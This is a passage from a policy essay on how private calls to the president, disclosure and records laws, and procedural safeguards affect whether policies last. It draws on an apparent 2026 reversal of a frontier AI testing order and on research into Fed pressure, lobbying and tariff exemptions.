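*Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) concerned political pressure on an agency. The Environmental Protection Agency had set limits on pollution from new coal-fired power plants after a series of meetings late in the rulemaking, including some with Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, and one with President Jimmy Carter. The D.C. Circuit upheld the limits. Judge Patricia Wald wrote that the agency did not have to disclose the meeting with Carter as long as the public record supported the rule. She acknowledged that a president's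 private prodding could lead an agency to a different result, but thought the president needed to be able to supervise agencies and speak frankly with them.

Courts are much stricter when an agency decides a particular case after a formal hearing, because the APA bans private contacts with the people deciding it. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), environmental groups cited press reports that the White House had pressed members of a cabinet-level committee to exempt timber sales from the Endangered Species Act. The Ninth Circuit held that the ban applied to the president and White House staff and ordered an inquiry into the contacts. The Clinton administration then withdrew the exemption request.

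None of these rulings would have covered the calls of May 2026, because Trump was deciding whether to sign his own order, and no agency had proposed a rule or held a hearing. They would matter if Congress gave Commerce the power to regulate model testing. A call from Sacks to the commerce secretary about a proposed rule would then probably belong in the public file. If Sacks instead called Trump, who then called the secretary, no rule on agency contacts would cover Sacks's call, and under *Costle* the department could keep Trump's call private. Strict disclosure rules at agencies therefore give a well-connected person one more reason to call the president.

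If Congress required a formal hearing before officials approved or blocked a model, *Portland Audubon* would bar the White House from privately contacting those officials about the merits of the decision. Congress seldom requires formal hearings for new programs because the hearings are slow, and a developer waiting to release a model would reasonably object to the delay.

### Logs, lobbying reports and part-time advisers

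The White House keeps a public log of some outside contacts under Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993, which governs how the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB, reviews important regulations. Only the head of OIRA or a chosen deputy may discuss a rule under review with people outside the government. OIRA must invite the agency that wrote the rule to any meeting, and must publish the date, participants and subject of each meeting or phone call.

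If a chip company lobbied OIRA over the export rule that BIS sent it in February 2026, the contact should appear in the log. The log does not summarize what anyone argued, but opponents can use it to find out who lobbied and when, and then ask about it. The May calls would not have appeared because the log covers regulations, not executive orders, and includes only contacts with OIRA's own staff.

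White House visitor logs have a similar gap. Obama began publishing most of them in 2009, Trump stopped in 2017 and Biden resumed. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit held that the public could not use the Freedom of Information Act to demand records of visits to the president's own offices, so presidents can largely choose whether to publish them. The logs might show a dinner or a meeting with Jensen Huang, but not a phone call.

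The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers calls to the president only indirectly. Companies and lobbying firms file quarterly reports on their spending, the issues they worked on and the parts of government they contacted, but they do not have to name the official, give the date or describe the conversation. A person counts as a lobbyist for a client only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who phones the president once or twice does not meet that test. Meta's report might show that it lobbied the White House about AI that spring, but not whether Zuckerberg called before or after Trump declined to sign, which is disputed.

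Sacks's case is different because he had been inside the government and still had an advisory role. As the White House's AI and crypto adviser, he was a special government employee, a category for people who expect to work no more than 130 days in a year. A criminal statute bars these employees from working on matters that affect their financial interests unless they get a waiver. The White House gave Sacks waivers in 2025 that let him work on cryptocurrency and AI despite his ties to an investment firm.

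That conflict-of-interest statute probably applied to his May 2026 call if he made it as co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, but not if he called as a private citizen and friend. If it did apply, the question would be whether his investments were large enough to matter or a waiver covered them. He did not have to tell anyone about the call in either role. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires advisory councils to hold open meetings and keep minutes, but it does not cover a member's own conversations with the president.

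Conflict-of-interest rules also do not address the danger in May, which was that the president would hear only one side. An adviser can give a one-sided account without having any investments, and having them does not make his advice wrong. Disclosing Sacks's holdings would help Trump judge his motives, but Bessent and Wiles still would not know from it that they needed to prepare a reply.

### Presidential records

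The Presidential Records Act of 1978 comes closest to covering the calls themselves. Congress passed it after Watergate to make presidents' official papers public property. It requires a president to ensure that official decisions are "adequately documented" and to preserve the records. Since 2014 it has also barred White House staff from using personal messaging accounts for official business unless they preserve copies. But the act applies to documents, so a phone call leaves a record only if someone logs it or writes about it.

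The act's legal status was in doubt when Sacks made his call. On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared it unconstitutional and concluded that the president "need not further comply with its dictates," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*. By custom, the executive branch treats that office's opinions as binding. The next day, the White House Counsel told staff to keep preserving most work records anyway. Staff needed to save text messages only if they were the only record of an official decision or action, or contained information not available elsewhere.

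Historians and watchdog groups sued, and Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for them on May 20, the day Sacks began raising concerns about the AI order. In *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), he held that the act was probably constitutional, noting that every president had complied with it for almost 50 years, including Trump in his first term. He ordered White House staff to follow it but declined to issue an order against Trump or Vance. According to CBS News, the injunction took effect on May 26, five days after Trump called off the signing.

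During those days, the White House worked under the counsel's memo, so an aide who received a text from Sacks on the night of May 20 could have summarized it in an email and deleted the original. Bates had identified a particular risk of losing messages on personal devices and records that the president or vice president creates, and a call to a president's own phone can easily go unrecorded. The official White House call log for January 6, 2021, for example, has a gap of more than seven hours, although other evidence shows that Trump made calls during that time.

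The government appealed. At a hearing in October, D.C. Circuit judges probed the limits of the president's claimed authority over his papers, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. Hallas (2026), in *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*, also reports that they pressed the government hard. No decision has been reported since, so the act's future is uncertain.

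Even full compliance with records rules would have revealed the call too late to help the officials who supported the AI order. The public can generally request presidential records five years after a president leaves office, which means 2034 for records from Trump's current term. A president can restrict confidential advice for up to 12 years, which could keep notes of Sacks's call closed until 2041. A congressional committee might get them sooner with a subpoena, but it would need to know what to request.

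The delay is meant to let advisers speak frankly. The government told Bates that disclosure would discourage them from doing so, and he replied that the years of secrecy largely solve that problem. The concern is reasonable, and it applies to safety warnings as much as to industry objections. An employee of an AI company who wanted to tell the president about a dangerous model might stay silent if the call would appear in a public log the next day.

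Telling the agencies in confidence would avoid much of that drawback. A rule could require the White House staff secretary to inform the agencies behind a cleared draft whenever an outsider's objection was about to stop it, and give them two days to respond. Bessent's staff would then have had a chance to answer the argument before Trump canceled the ceremony, and the caller's name could have stayed out of the newspapers. Only the president could impose such a rule on his own staff without a constitutional fight, and he could waive it at any time. The rule would also fail if he told nobody why he had changed his mind.

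## Statistical studies of how long policies last

A rule that a president can waive at any time may still last for decades. Political scientists have studied which executive orders, agencies, programs and laws survive, partly to test theories like those of Moe and of McCubbins and colleagues. Most of this research is about what happens after an election, so it applies only indirectly to a president who changes his mind after a phone call.

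### Which executive orders presidents revoke

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) examined executive orders from 1937 to 2013. Thrower used survival analysis, which estimates how an order's features and the political climate change its risk of revocation over time and can include orders still in force. Her theory predicted that presidents would revoke more orders from predecessors they disagreed with. It also predicted that orders would be more vulnerable if the issuing president's party had controlled Congress when he signed them, because he would have made fewer compromises. Her results supported the theory.

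In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky (2024) extended the data behind those results to January 2021 and reran the analysis. They report in the supplement that the original data had attributed 65 revocations to the wrong president. Correcting the errors left the estimates much the same, but adding or dropping control variables could make almost any of the main effects positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. The effect of disagreement between presidents was the most robust.

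A revocation may also have no practical effect. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data, and the White House described those orders as "obsolete or inactive." Conversely, no president has revoked roughly three quarters of orders, but many of these may survive only because nobody has bothered to remove them.

Counting only revocations also misses smaller changes. *Between Two Fires*, an unsigned manuscript, reports that presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, amending 21%, revoking 31% and superseding 9%, with some overlap. Presidents altered fewer orders when they faced an opposing or internally united Congress, or when the public disapproved of them. If the frontier AI order had been in force in May 2026, cutting its review window from 90 days to 30 would have amended the order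 without revoking it.

### Outcomes that a signature cannot undo

Lowande and Poznansky think earlier research paid too little attention to what an order had already done. President Biden paused construction of Trump's wall on the Mexican border in 2021, but miles of it are still standing. To stop the work, the government had to cancel contracts and change its positions in lawsuits over land and environmental reviews.

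One study classified an order's outcome as hard to undo if the order released assets or people that the government could not get back, moved or altered property, or assigned assets or people to a specific purpose. About 41% of some 6,500 orders met at least one of these conditions. Presidents eventually revoked 21% of those orders, compared with 30% of the rest.

They then estimated the risk of revocation in the next presidential term, which averaged 11%. An outcome that was hard to undo lowered the risk by about 6.6 percentage points, while a successor from the other party raised it by about 4.5. Among orders with outcomes that were hard to undo, a change of party had no clear effect, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that it affected these orders differently from the others.

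The classification is fairly crude. A computer program sorted 63% of the orders by phrases in their titles, and the two researchers read the rest without knowing when or by which president they were issued. They assumed that officials had carried out every order. Some of the surviving orders had probably already served their purpose, so no later president had a reason to revoke them.

Their case studies illustrate the mechanism better. In 2015 President Obama recalled tracked armored vehicles, grenade launchers and bayonets that the military had given to local police. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the Defense Department had scrapped most of the equipment, and in Michigan the National Guard had blown up old vehicles for target practice. The value of controlled military equipment in circulation fell slightly in the eighteen months after Trump's revocation.

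Obama had a similar problem with the prison at Guantánamo Bay. In 2009 he ordered officials to close it within a year, but he never managed to. The Bush administration had gathered little evidence that a court would accept, and some of its evidence came from coercive interrogation. That left officials with prisoners they could not easily try, release or send elsewhere.

These examples also show a weakness in using revocation to measure whether a policy lasts. Obama's order on police equipment counts as revoked, though much of its effect remained. The diffusion rule on AI chips would have counted as surviving for eighteen months after Commerce stopped enforcing it.

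### Agencies, programs and major laws

*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) tests whether agencies last longer when Congress shields them from the president. It covers 423 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. The government had terminated 59% of them by 1997, and the median agency lasted ten years.

His survival model controlled for an agency's function, its size, whether it was meant to be temporary, and whether opposing parties controlled Congress and the presidency when it began. Agencies that Congress created by statute were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to survive fifteen years than those created by executive action, and 20 to 30 points more likely to survive fifty. Agencies also tended to last longer if they were exempt from normal White House budget review or had limits on how many leaders could belong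 to one party.

Lewis argues that insulated agencies last longer partly because repeal bills are hard to pass and partly because Congress has less desire to abolish agencies whose policies stay closer to what its members want. He had no measure of agencies' policies, so he assumed that insulation keeps them closer. His best evidence for this is that agencies with limits on party membership lasted longer, even though such limits do not make an agency legally harder to abolish. However, only 23 agencies had them.

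In an earlier article, *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main causes of termination. An agency's risk of termination rose when its opponents gained power.

Lewis measured how long organizations lasted, which may differ from how long their policies lasted. Officials usually move a terminated agency's work elsewhere. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it closed four smaller narcotics agencies. Lewis counted these as four terminations, even though drug enforcement grew stronger. He did not count a name change alone as a termination, so by his measure the government's AI testing center would have survived both times it was renamed, regardless of any change in its independence.

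Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) studied federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. They found that a program was less likely to survive when the balance of parties in Congress had changed since it began, which fits Lewis's finding on turnover. But most domestic programs distribute money to people or local governments who will defend them, while a rule requiring AI developers to submit models for testing has no such recipients.

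In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied which major laws Congress later amended. They argue that a law's chances of being amended depend partly on conditions when it passed, especially whether opposing parties shared power and how far the House and Senate disagreed. Amendments can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, so counting them does not measure how often laws are reversed. The EU's 2026 changes to its AI Act, for example, delayed some duties and added a new ban.

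Even a large benefits program can lose important parts. Scheffler (2024) describes provisions of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, that Congress or the courts later removed or cut back, some before they had taken effect. He partly attributes this to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs," in which choices that help a law pass can make it easier to dismantle. A provision that hasn't taken effect has also had no chance to win support from the people it would benefit.

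### Obama's policies under Trump

*Presidential Administration in a Regime of Separated Powers* (Mashaw and Berke, 2018) compares what Obama and Trump did on immigration, climate change and the organization of government. Mashaw and Berke found that presidential policies generally did not last, and called the speed with which Trump's administration undid Obama's work "impressive." They attributed what little durability Obama's policies had to political constraints, rather than to legal constraints or the amount of legal process behind the policies.

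This is the most direct challenge to procedural entrenchment in this literature. But Mashaw and Berke chose subjects on which the two presidents sharply disagreed, where policies should be least likely to last. They also wrote early in Trump's first term, before the courts had finished reviewing several of his reversals.

The Obama administration created the deportation-relief program in the *Regents* case by memorandum in 2012, without public comment. It outlasted Trump's first term because his officials had not properly explained their decision to end it. The program's political popularity may have discouraged another attempt, but the steps required to end it protected it more than the few steps taken to create it.

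### Procedure, facts or agreement?

A policy can survive because of the procedure behind it, because it has created beneficiaries or conditions that are hard to undo, or because the next government agrees with it. The evidence is strongest for agreement. Disagreement between presidents was the most robust predictor of revoked orders, and agencies and programs were both at greater risk when party control changed. Biden's AI order fits this pattern, since Trump's officials kept much of what they agreed with.

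There is also good evidence that policies last longer when they create facts that are hard to undo, though it comes mainly from one statistical study and its cases. Such facts make a reversal harder, while groups that benefit from a policy can actively fight one. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a formal model, suggests that a president's order can last if it strengthens the groups it helps, because this reduces later opposition. An AI testing program might create such a group among security firms and the companies that buy tested models, but only after running for some time.

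The case for procedure is weaker, partly because researchers have barely measured it. Agencies created by statute lasted longer, and a statute must pass more veto points than an order. But Congress usually writes a policy into law only when many members support it, so that support could explain the longer survival as much as the legal form does. A fair test would compare equally popular policies made with different amounts of procedure, which none of these studies could do.

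### Insulated agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Lewis's data come from a period when Congress could protect the leaders of many agencies from dismissal. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Trump had lawfully fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, in March 2025. According to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the law allowed the president to remove her only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office." The only reason the administration gave her was that her service was inconsistent with its priorities.

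The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection. Schonfeld reports in *Supreme Court strengthens Trump’s firing power at independent agencies* (2026) that the ruling stands to affect about two dozen agencies run by boards or commissions. The Court made an exception for governors of the Federal Reserve, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies* (2026).

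The table shows Lewis's estimates alongside the likely consequences. The middle column, calculated from his coefficients, gives an agency's expected lifetime relative to that of an otherwise similar agency without the feature.

| Feature | Relative lifetime | Likely effect of the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 1.6 times as long | Little; abolishing the agency still takes a new law |
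| Outside the president's power to reorganize | 11.6 times, but only one such agency ended | Little; that power lapsed in the 1980s |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | 4.1 times | A president can fire leaders whose budget requests he dislikes |
| Leaders with fixed terms | 1.5 times, but statistically weak | A president can end a term early |
| Limit on members from one party | 3.2 times | A president can fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty |

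Fixed terms had the weakest effect in Lewis's model, so the ruling may not shorten agencies' lives much. The ruling is a bigger problem for his explanation of why they survive. If the president can fire a commission's members, its policies may move toward the president's views, and Congress may lose interest in protecting it. The agency could also keep its name and budget while dropping the policy Congress created it to carry out.

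The old protection was also limited. Lewis cites research finding that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through ordinary appointments. That delay would still have greatly helped an AI safety policy if someone had phoned the president to urge its reversal. Now a president persuaded by such a call could dismiss the commissioners who defend the policy on the same day.

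In Tsebelis's terms, Congress has lost most of its ability to create a veto player inside the executive branch whose job is secure and whose views differ from the president's. Supporters of the ruling can answer that voters elect the president but not commissioners, though this argument is weaker when no election prompted the change.

### A laboratory, a memorandum and released weights

Lowande and Poznansky did not study AI policy, but their rules for classifying orders help to show which AI policies would leave lasting results.

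An order creating a government testing laboratory would probably count as hard to undo, because it would assign staff and secure facilities to a new purpose. The study's examples of such orders include one that created a consumer information center. Task forces and working groups usually count as easy to undo because they borrow existing staff, so the task force that the AI Safety Institute started in 2024 would probably count as easy to undo.

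A laboratory is less safe than the label implies. An administration can cut its budget or let its experts leave, and the country would then need years to recruit and train replacements. Closing a laboratory is therefore also hard to undo, and a president who regretted doing so on a caller's advice could not restore it just by signing an order.

A signed memorandum directing agencies to test models would count as easy to undo, since it only governs what officials do in the future. Some of its results could still outlast it. If testers find a security flaw and the developer fixes it, canceling the memorandum does not bring the flaw back.

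Releasing a model's weights to the public is the most permanent of the three. The closest match among Lowande and Poznansky's examples is declassified information, which a government can label secret again but cannot take back from the people who have read it. An order that allowed companies to release weights would count as easy to undo, because the order itself would release nothing. But once a company had released its weights, revoking the order would not recall the copies.

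Releasing a dangerous model can't be undone, so a rule against it fails if its opponents succeed even once. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone persuades a president to suspend the rule long enough to allow a release. The rule then has only about a 60% chance of holding for ten years. The 5% is invented, but even a small yearly risk adds up over time.

Wrongly holding back a safe model is easier to correct than wrongly releasing a dangerous one, because officials can allow the release later. The delay still does harm, since outside researchers cannot study the model and foreign developers may release something similar, after which the restriction protects very little. Even so, the difference is a reason to require a short waiting period or a second signature before permanent steps, and to let officials change other policies more freely. A similar distinction applies to chip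 exports. The Commerce Department could in principle withdraw its approvals for chips that Nvidia had not yet shipped to China, but it would have little hope of recovering chips already installed there.

### Reversals missing from the data

These studies mostly measure what successors and political opponents do, which is their biggest gap for the question of personalized reversals. Trump canceled the May signing without an election or a change of party. An unsigned draft never enters a dataset of executive orders, so the dataset would list the order he signed in June as one order still in force and would not show that the government's review had lost 60 days. The H20 decision would be missing too, because officials changed only how they answered license applications.

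Presidents often revoke their own orders. Lowande and Poznansky note that in about 29% of revocations, the president who revoked the order had also signed it. That is about 460 of the roughly 1,600 revocations in the data. Many were probably routine updates, and the data do not record why the president acted or whom he had spoken to. A researcher could search presidential libraries for private contacts behind these cases, though telephone calls would often have left no record.

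The same archives could provide a better test of procedural entrenchment. Rudalevige has urged scholars to study whether the way officials draft an order affects how long it lasts, and Thrower took up the suggestion in Notice & Comment and set out areas for research. Such a study could compare orders that many agencies had cleared with orders that the White House wrote largely alone. It would have to control for how controversial each order was, because a contested order may both go through more rounds of clearance and attract more opponents.

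## Studies that measure what personal access buys

Records of revoked orders seldom show whom a president had talked to beforehand. For a few other kinds of decision, economists have better data, such as presidents' daily schedules, White House visitor logs, lobbyists' income and campaign donations. Their main difficulty is separating the effect of access from the effect of merit. A president may call an official because the economy is in trouble, and a company with good connections may also have a good case.

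### Nixon and the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve sets American interest rates and is unusually independent of the White House. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, searched the daily schedules of every president from Franklin Roosevelt to Barack Obama and found more than 800 meetings, phone calls and meals with Fed officials. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6.

The counts alone are weak evidence, since presidents also consult the Fed about recessions. Drechsel therefore relies on an episode with a political motive. Nixon blamed tight money for his defeat in the 1960 election, and in 1970 he made Arthur Burns, a friend and former White House adviser, chair of the Fed. At the swearing-in, he joked that he hoped Burns would independently conclude that "my views are the ones that should be followed." The two men met 34 times in the second half of 1971, with an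 election a year away. In February 1972, Nixon told an adviser on a secret White House recording, "War is going to be declared if he doesn't come around some." Burns wrote in his diary that month that he had reassured the president about the money supply.

Drechsel put the contacts into a statistical model with interest rates, prices and output from 1933 to 2016. He counts a rise in contacts as political pressure when it comes with lower interest rates and higher prices, and he uses late 1971 as a known example. Ten extra contacts in a quarter lower interest rates by about one percentage point at first and raise the price level by about 4% after several years. Drechsel estimates that six months of pressure half as heavy as Nixon's would leave prices about 7% higher after a decade. Output and unemployment do not improve, though the president wanted a boom.

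The model assumes that pressure raises prices at first, so the finding is how large and lasting the rise is. Two simpler methods also produce a large rise. A more serious objection is that the results depend heavily on 1971, when Nixon also ended the dollar's link to gold. Handlan (2024), in *Discussion*, raised the many other shocks of that decade. Drechsel answers by ignoring the contacts and looking for any inflationary shock in 1971, and the effect on prices then soon fades. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s gives results similar to the original ones.

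Burns may not have needed persuading, since he blamed inflation on causes such as union power rather than easy money. Drechsel admits that the diary contains no "smoking gun." But by an earlier estimate, the Fed eased policy in the last quarter of 1971 by more than 1.5 percentage points beyond what economic conditions explained.

The Fed had far more procedural protection than any American AI agency has now. Its governors serve long fixed terms, and Burns needed a committee's votes. Between his arrival and Nixon's re-election, committee members cast 22 dissenting votes, 20 of them for tighter policy. From then until Nixon resigned, 12 of 17 dissents favored looser policy. The votes are good evidence that Burns leaned toward easy money before the election, but the committee did not stop him.

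Meeting counts miss pressure that presidents apply in public. *Jawboning the Fed* (October 2026) uses Reuters reports of such pressure and finds that investors' interest-rate expectations respond to pressure from the president but not to political pressure in general. The response to demands for lower rates more than doubles when the president's party holds a majority on the Fed's board. The president's power over appointments is a likelier explanation than a weakening economy, which could cause both the demands and the expectation of lower rates but would not explain why the board's makeup matters. The president now has even more power over officials' jobs at most other independent agencies, because *Trump v. Slaughter* lets him fire their leaders.

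### Executives' visits and lobbyists' earnings

Brown and Huang (2020), in *All the president's friends*, used the Obama White House's visitor logs to study how companies' share prices moved around their executives' visits. The data covered nearly 2,300 meetings from 2009 to 2015, according to Fortune (2017). From ten days before a meeting to forty days after it, the company's shares gained about 0.9% more than market movements would predict. Most of the gain came from meetings with the president and his top aides.

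Brown and Huang tested the effect of access in two ways. After canceled visits, the companies' shares showed no clear gain, which suggests that the meeting itself mattered and not just the circumstances that led to the invitation. When Trump's victory in 2016 suddenly ended some companies' access, their shares did worse than those of other companies. The second test is weaker, because companies close to Obama's officials may also have been those that stood to lose from Trump's policies.

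A rise in share price doesn't show what the executive got from the meeting. Conversable Economist's *Corporate Benefits from White House Visits* (2017) lists innocent reasons for such visits, such as officials wanting to learn how a policy is affecting the economy. Companies received more government contracts afterward, but the Cato Institute's *All the President's Friends* estimates that the profit from those contracts equals only about 11% of the share gain. The rest could come from lighter regulation, early knowledge of government plans, or investors' optimism. Brown and Huang also found signs of regulatory relief, but they measured it by the tone of news reports.

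People also sell access. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, followed lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by 24% and stayed down for a long time. The loss was larger when the senator was more senior. The lobbyists knew as much about lawmaking as before, so the connection must have been worth a good deal to their clients. Senators who are losing influence may be more likely to retire, which could exaggerate the effect. But the drop also appears in a small group of unexpected departures, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010).

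Lobbying fees measure what clients think access is worth, and clients can be wrong. Clients can also be paying for a lobbyist's knowledge of one senator. A lobbyist who can predict how that senator will react to a proposal has useful information to sell until the senator leaves, even if the senator does no favors.

In both studies the advantage shrank once the politician lost power. A company with a friend in the White House therefore has good reason to put its gains in a form that will outlast the friendship, such as a final rule or a statute. Procedural entrenchment can protect a concession won through private access just as well as it protects a safety policy.

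### Exemptions from the China tariffs

In July 2018 the first Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, and the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) let companies apply for exemptions, one product at a time. Anyone could comment on a request within 14 days, and the applicant then had a week to answer. Officials were supposed to consider whether the tariff would cause severe economic harm, whether the product was available outside China, and whether it was important to "Made in China 2025," a Chinese plan to dominate high-tech manufacturing. USTR published its decisions. It denied 87% of about 53,000 requests, according to GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (2021).

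*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) matched 7,015 exemption requests from publicly traded companies with donations by the companies' political action committees, which collect money from employees and give it to candidates. The donations came from the 2016 election cycle, before companies could have known that they would need exemptions. USTR approved 14.6% of these requests. The table shows how much each factor changed the chance of approval, with donations and lobbying measured relative to a company's assets.

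| Factor | Change in chance of approval (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Product linked to Made in China 2025 | −67.3 |
| Donations to Republicans one standard deviation higher | +3.9 |
| Donations to Democrats one standard deviation higher | −3.4 |
| Substitutes available outside China | −3.3 |
| Lobbying spending one standard deviation higher | +2.2 |
| Finished product rather than a part | −1.7 (not statistically significant) |

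An approval was valuable. It raised the market value of the median company by about $51 million.

The donations to Democrats are the best evidence of favoritism, because it is hard to see how donating to the other party would weaken a company's case or leave officials less informed. Companies that gave to Republicans, by contrast, might have had stronger cases or better chances to explain them to officials. The effects were larger for donations to senators, especially those on committees with influence over trade. Companies that hired lobbyists with ties to the Trump administration also did better, but companies that donated to Trump's inauguration did not.

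Stephen Vaughn, who oversaw the process as USTR's general counsel, called any suggestion of partisan bias "utterly false" and said that career staff had reviewed the requests, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Donations Improved Odds of Avoiding Trump Tariffs, Study Finds* (2024). *Section 301 and politics* (Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg, 2024) found that approvals rose with a county's Republican vote share, so officials may have been favoring Republican counties rather than donors. Fotak and colleagues still found an effect of donations when they excluded Republican states and when they allowed for differences between states. The effect of lobbying became statistically uncertain in several of these checks.

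Lobbying may also have improved some decisions. Yan (2025) models it as a way for companies to tell officials which tariffs do the most harm, and estimates that it reduced the total welfare loss by roughly 18%. Because the model assumes that lobbying carries information, it can't rule out favoritism. Both accounts could be right if officials learned from lobbying where tariffs hurt most and then favored donors among the affected companies.

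### Did the paperwork restrain favoritism?

The official criteria restrained USTR to some extent. Fotak and colleagues estimate that without political spending it would have approved 94 fewer requests in their sample, out of a little over 1,020. This figure is net of the approvals that companies lost because of their politics. Officials almost never exempted a product linked to Made in China 2025, so a well-connected company had little to gain by asking. Favoritism probably had more room in judgments about economic harm, where honest reviewers could disagree.

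But the paperwork also gave a reassuring picture of a process whose most important step was barely documented. GAO examined 12 exemption files from the later rounds of tariffs. Junior reviewers had written down their recommendations and reasons, but the general counsel's comment box in the same database was empty in every file. The Trade Representative never overturned the general counsel's recommendations, and in one case the general counsel had reversed a recommendation to deny the request. USTR told companies why it denied requests but not why it granted them. GAO did not allege favoritism, and 12 files cannot represent 53,000 requests. Still, written reasons from the general counsel would have been the best answer to the accusation that Vaughn later rejected.

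The interagency review also had a gap. Up to 22 agencies could comment, but at the step set aside for their review, USTR sent them only the requests it planned to grant, so they might have caught an undeserved approval there but not an undeserved refusal. If Fotak and colleagues are right, USTR punished Democratic donors about as strongly as it rewarded Republican ones, so this step left about half of the bias unchecked.

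For comparison, Fotak and colleagues looked at exemptions from the steel and aluminum tariffs, which the Commerce Department handled under an inspector general's oversight. They found that donations had no effect on approvals, and they credit the greater transparency and oversight. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Commerce approved 89% of the requests in their sample, so a friendly official had fewer favors to give. Other researchers studied a larger set of steel requests and found that lobbying did influence the decisions.

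The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General also found problems that donation data would miss. Its report, *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019), covers more than 100 meetings and phone calls between officials and interested parties that had no official record of what was discussed. Commerce also changed one of its screening criteria within days of hearing from a company that objected to exemptions, and investigators found no sign that applicants had a chance to respond. Fotak and colleagues measured the political spending of applicants, not objectors, so their test could not detect influence by objectors.

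The paperwork was most useful for making favoritism measurable. Because USTR published each request and decision, outsiders could compare thousands of similar cases and find a pattern that wasn't visible in any single file. They found it too late to help the companies that USTR had turned down, since most exemptions had expired by the end of 2020. Investors seem to have noticed earlier. Share prices rose less after an approval if the company's donations had already made approval likely, which suggests that favoritism continued even though investors partly expected it. Jesus Salas, one of Fotak's co-authors, argued in a CNN report carried by KEYT that the process needs more transparency and more oversight from Congress, though their evidence supports the call for oversight more strongly than the call for transparency.

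### Newer evidence on donors and technology companies

Research since Trump's return to office is less conclusive. Koch and Schiereck, in *How CEO donations drive stock prices*, found that after the 2024 election, shares of companies with Republican-leaning chief executives gained 3.5 percentage points more than shares of companies with Democratic-leaning ones. Investors may have expected favors for friends of the new president, Republican policies that would help the industries where Republican-leaning executives are common, or both. The comparison alone cannot separate these explanations.

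Most of the work that includes technology companies only counts benefits. Moore (2025) looked for government favors to more than 150 top donors to Trump's inauguration and his White House ballroom, including Meta and Amazon. A newspaper investigation, reposted by Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2025), examined people and companies that had given at least $250,000 to causes Trump supported. More than half had benefited from his administration's actions or statements, or belonged to an industry that had. The newspaper acknowledged that nobody can prove the donations led to the favors. These counts also don't compare donors with similar companies that gave nothing, even though a broad cut in regulation would help most large companies whether or not they had donated.

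Public Citizen, a campaign group, lists technology billionaires whom Trump appointed to his council of science advisers, including Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sergey Brin and Jensen Huang. The list shows who has formal access to the president, but not what they have gained from it.

Publicity may not change companies' behavior for long. *The Price of Political Ties* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2026) found that companies cut back visible political donations when public attention to an issue surged and resumed them once that attention faded. But *Guilty by Political Association* (2026) found that companies connected to a member of Congress lost market value after news first broke of a scandal involving that member, partly because the member became less able to do them favors.

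### Applying the findings to AI policy

The licenses for selling AI chips to China resemble the tariff exemptions most closely, because companies file applications and officials approve or deny them. The records that Congress released in November 2026 do not allow a similar study of sellers, because the approved chips came from just two companies, Nvidia and AMD, too few to compare connected sellers with unconnected ones. Researchers might learn more by comparing the Chinese buyers, or by checking whether approvals sped up after meetings between Huang and Trump.

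A general safety rule is harder to study than exemptions. Favoritism in exemptions appears as different treatment of similar companies, but a shorter review window for frontier models applies to every developer. There is also only one such decision, and no agreed measure of whether it was good, whereas most economists would count lasting inflation with no gain in output as a bad result. Cutting the government's review from 90 days to 30 could be a favor to industry or the correction of a mistake, depending on how long testers need.

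Even a strong average effect is weak evidence about a single case. In the tariff study, an otherwise average company whose donations to Republicans were one standard deviation higher would have had about an 18.5% chance of approval instead of 14.6%. Roughly four in five of its approvals would have happened anyway, so a critic who called any one of them a bought favor would usually be wrong. Similarly, these studies make it more believable that a private call can change a president's decision, but they cannot show that any of the calls of May 2026 did so.

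## Evidence that procedure locks in bad decisions

Even if private calls often lead presidents to make bad decisions, procedures meant to prevent those decisions could do more harm than the calls. A review or waiting period that delays a favor to a friend also delays fixing a rule that no longer works. Critics have argued for more than thirty years that such safeguards already burden the American government too much.

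### Do procedures make rules slow?

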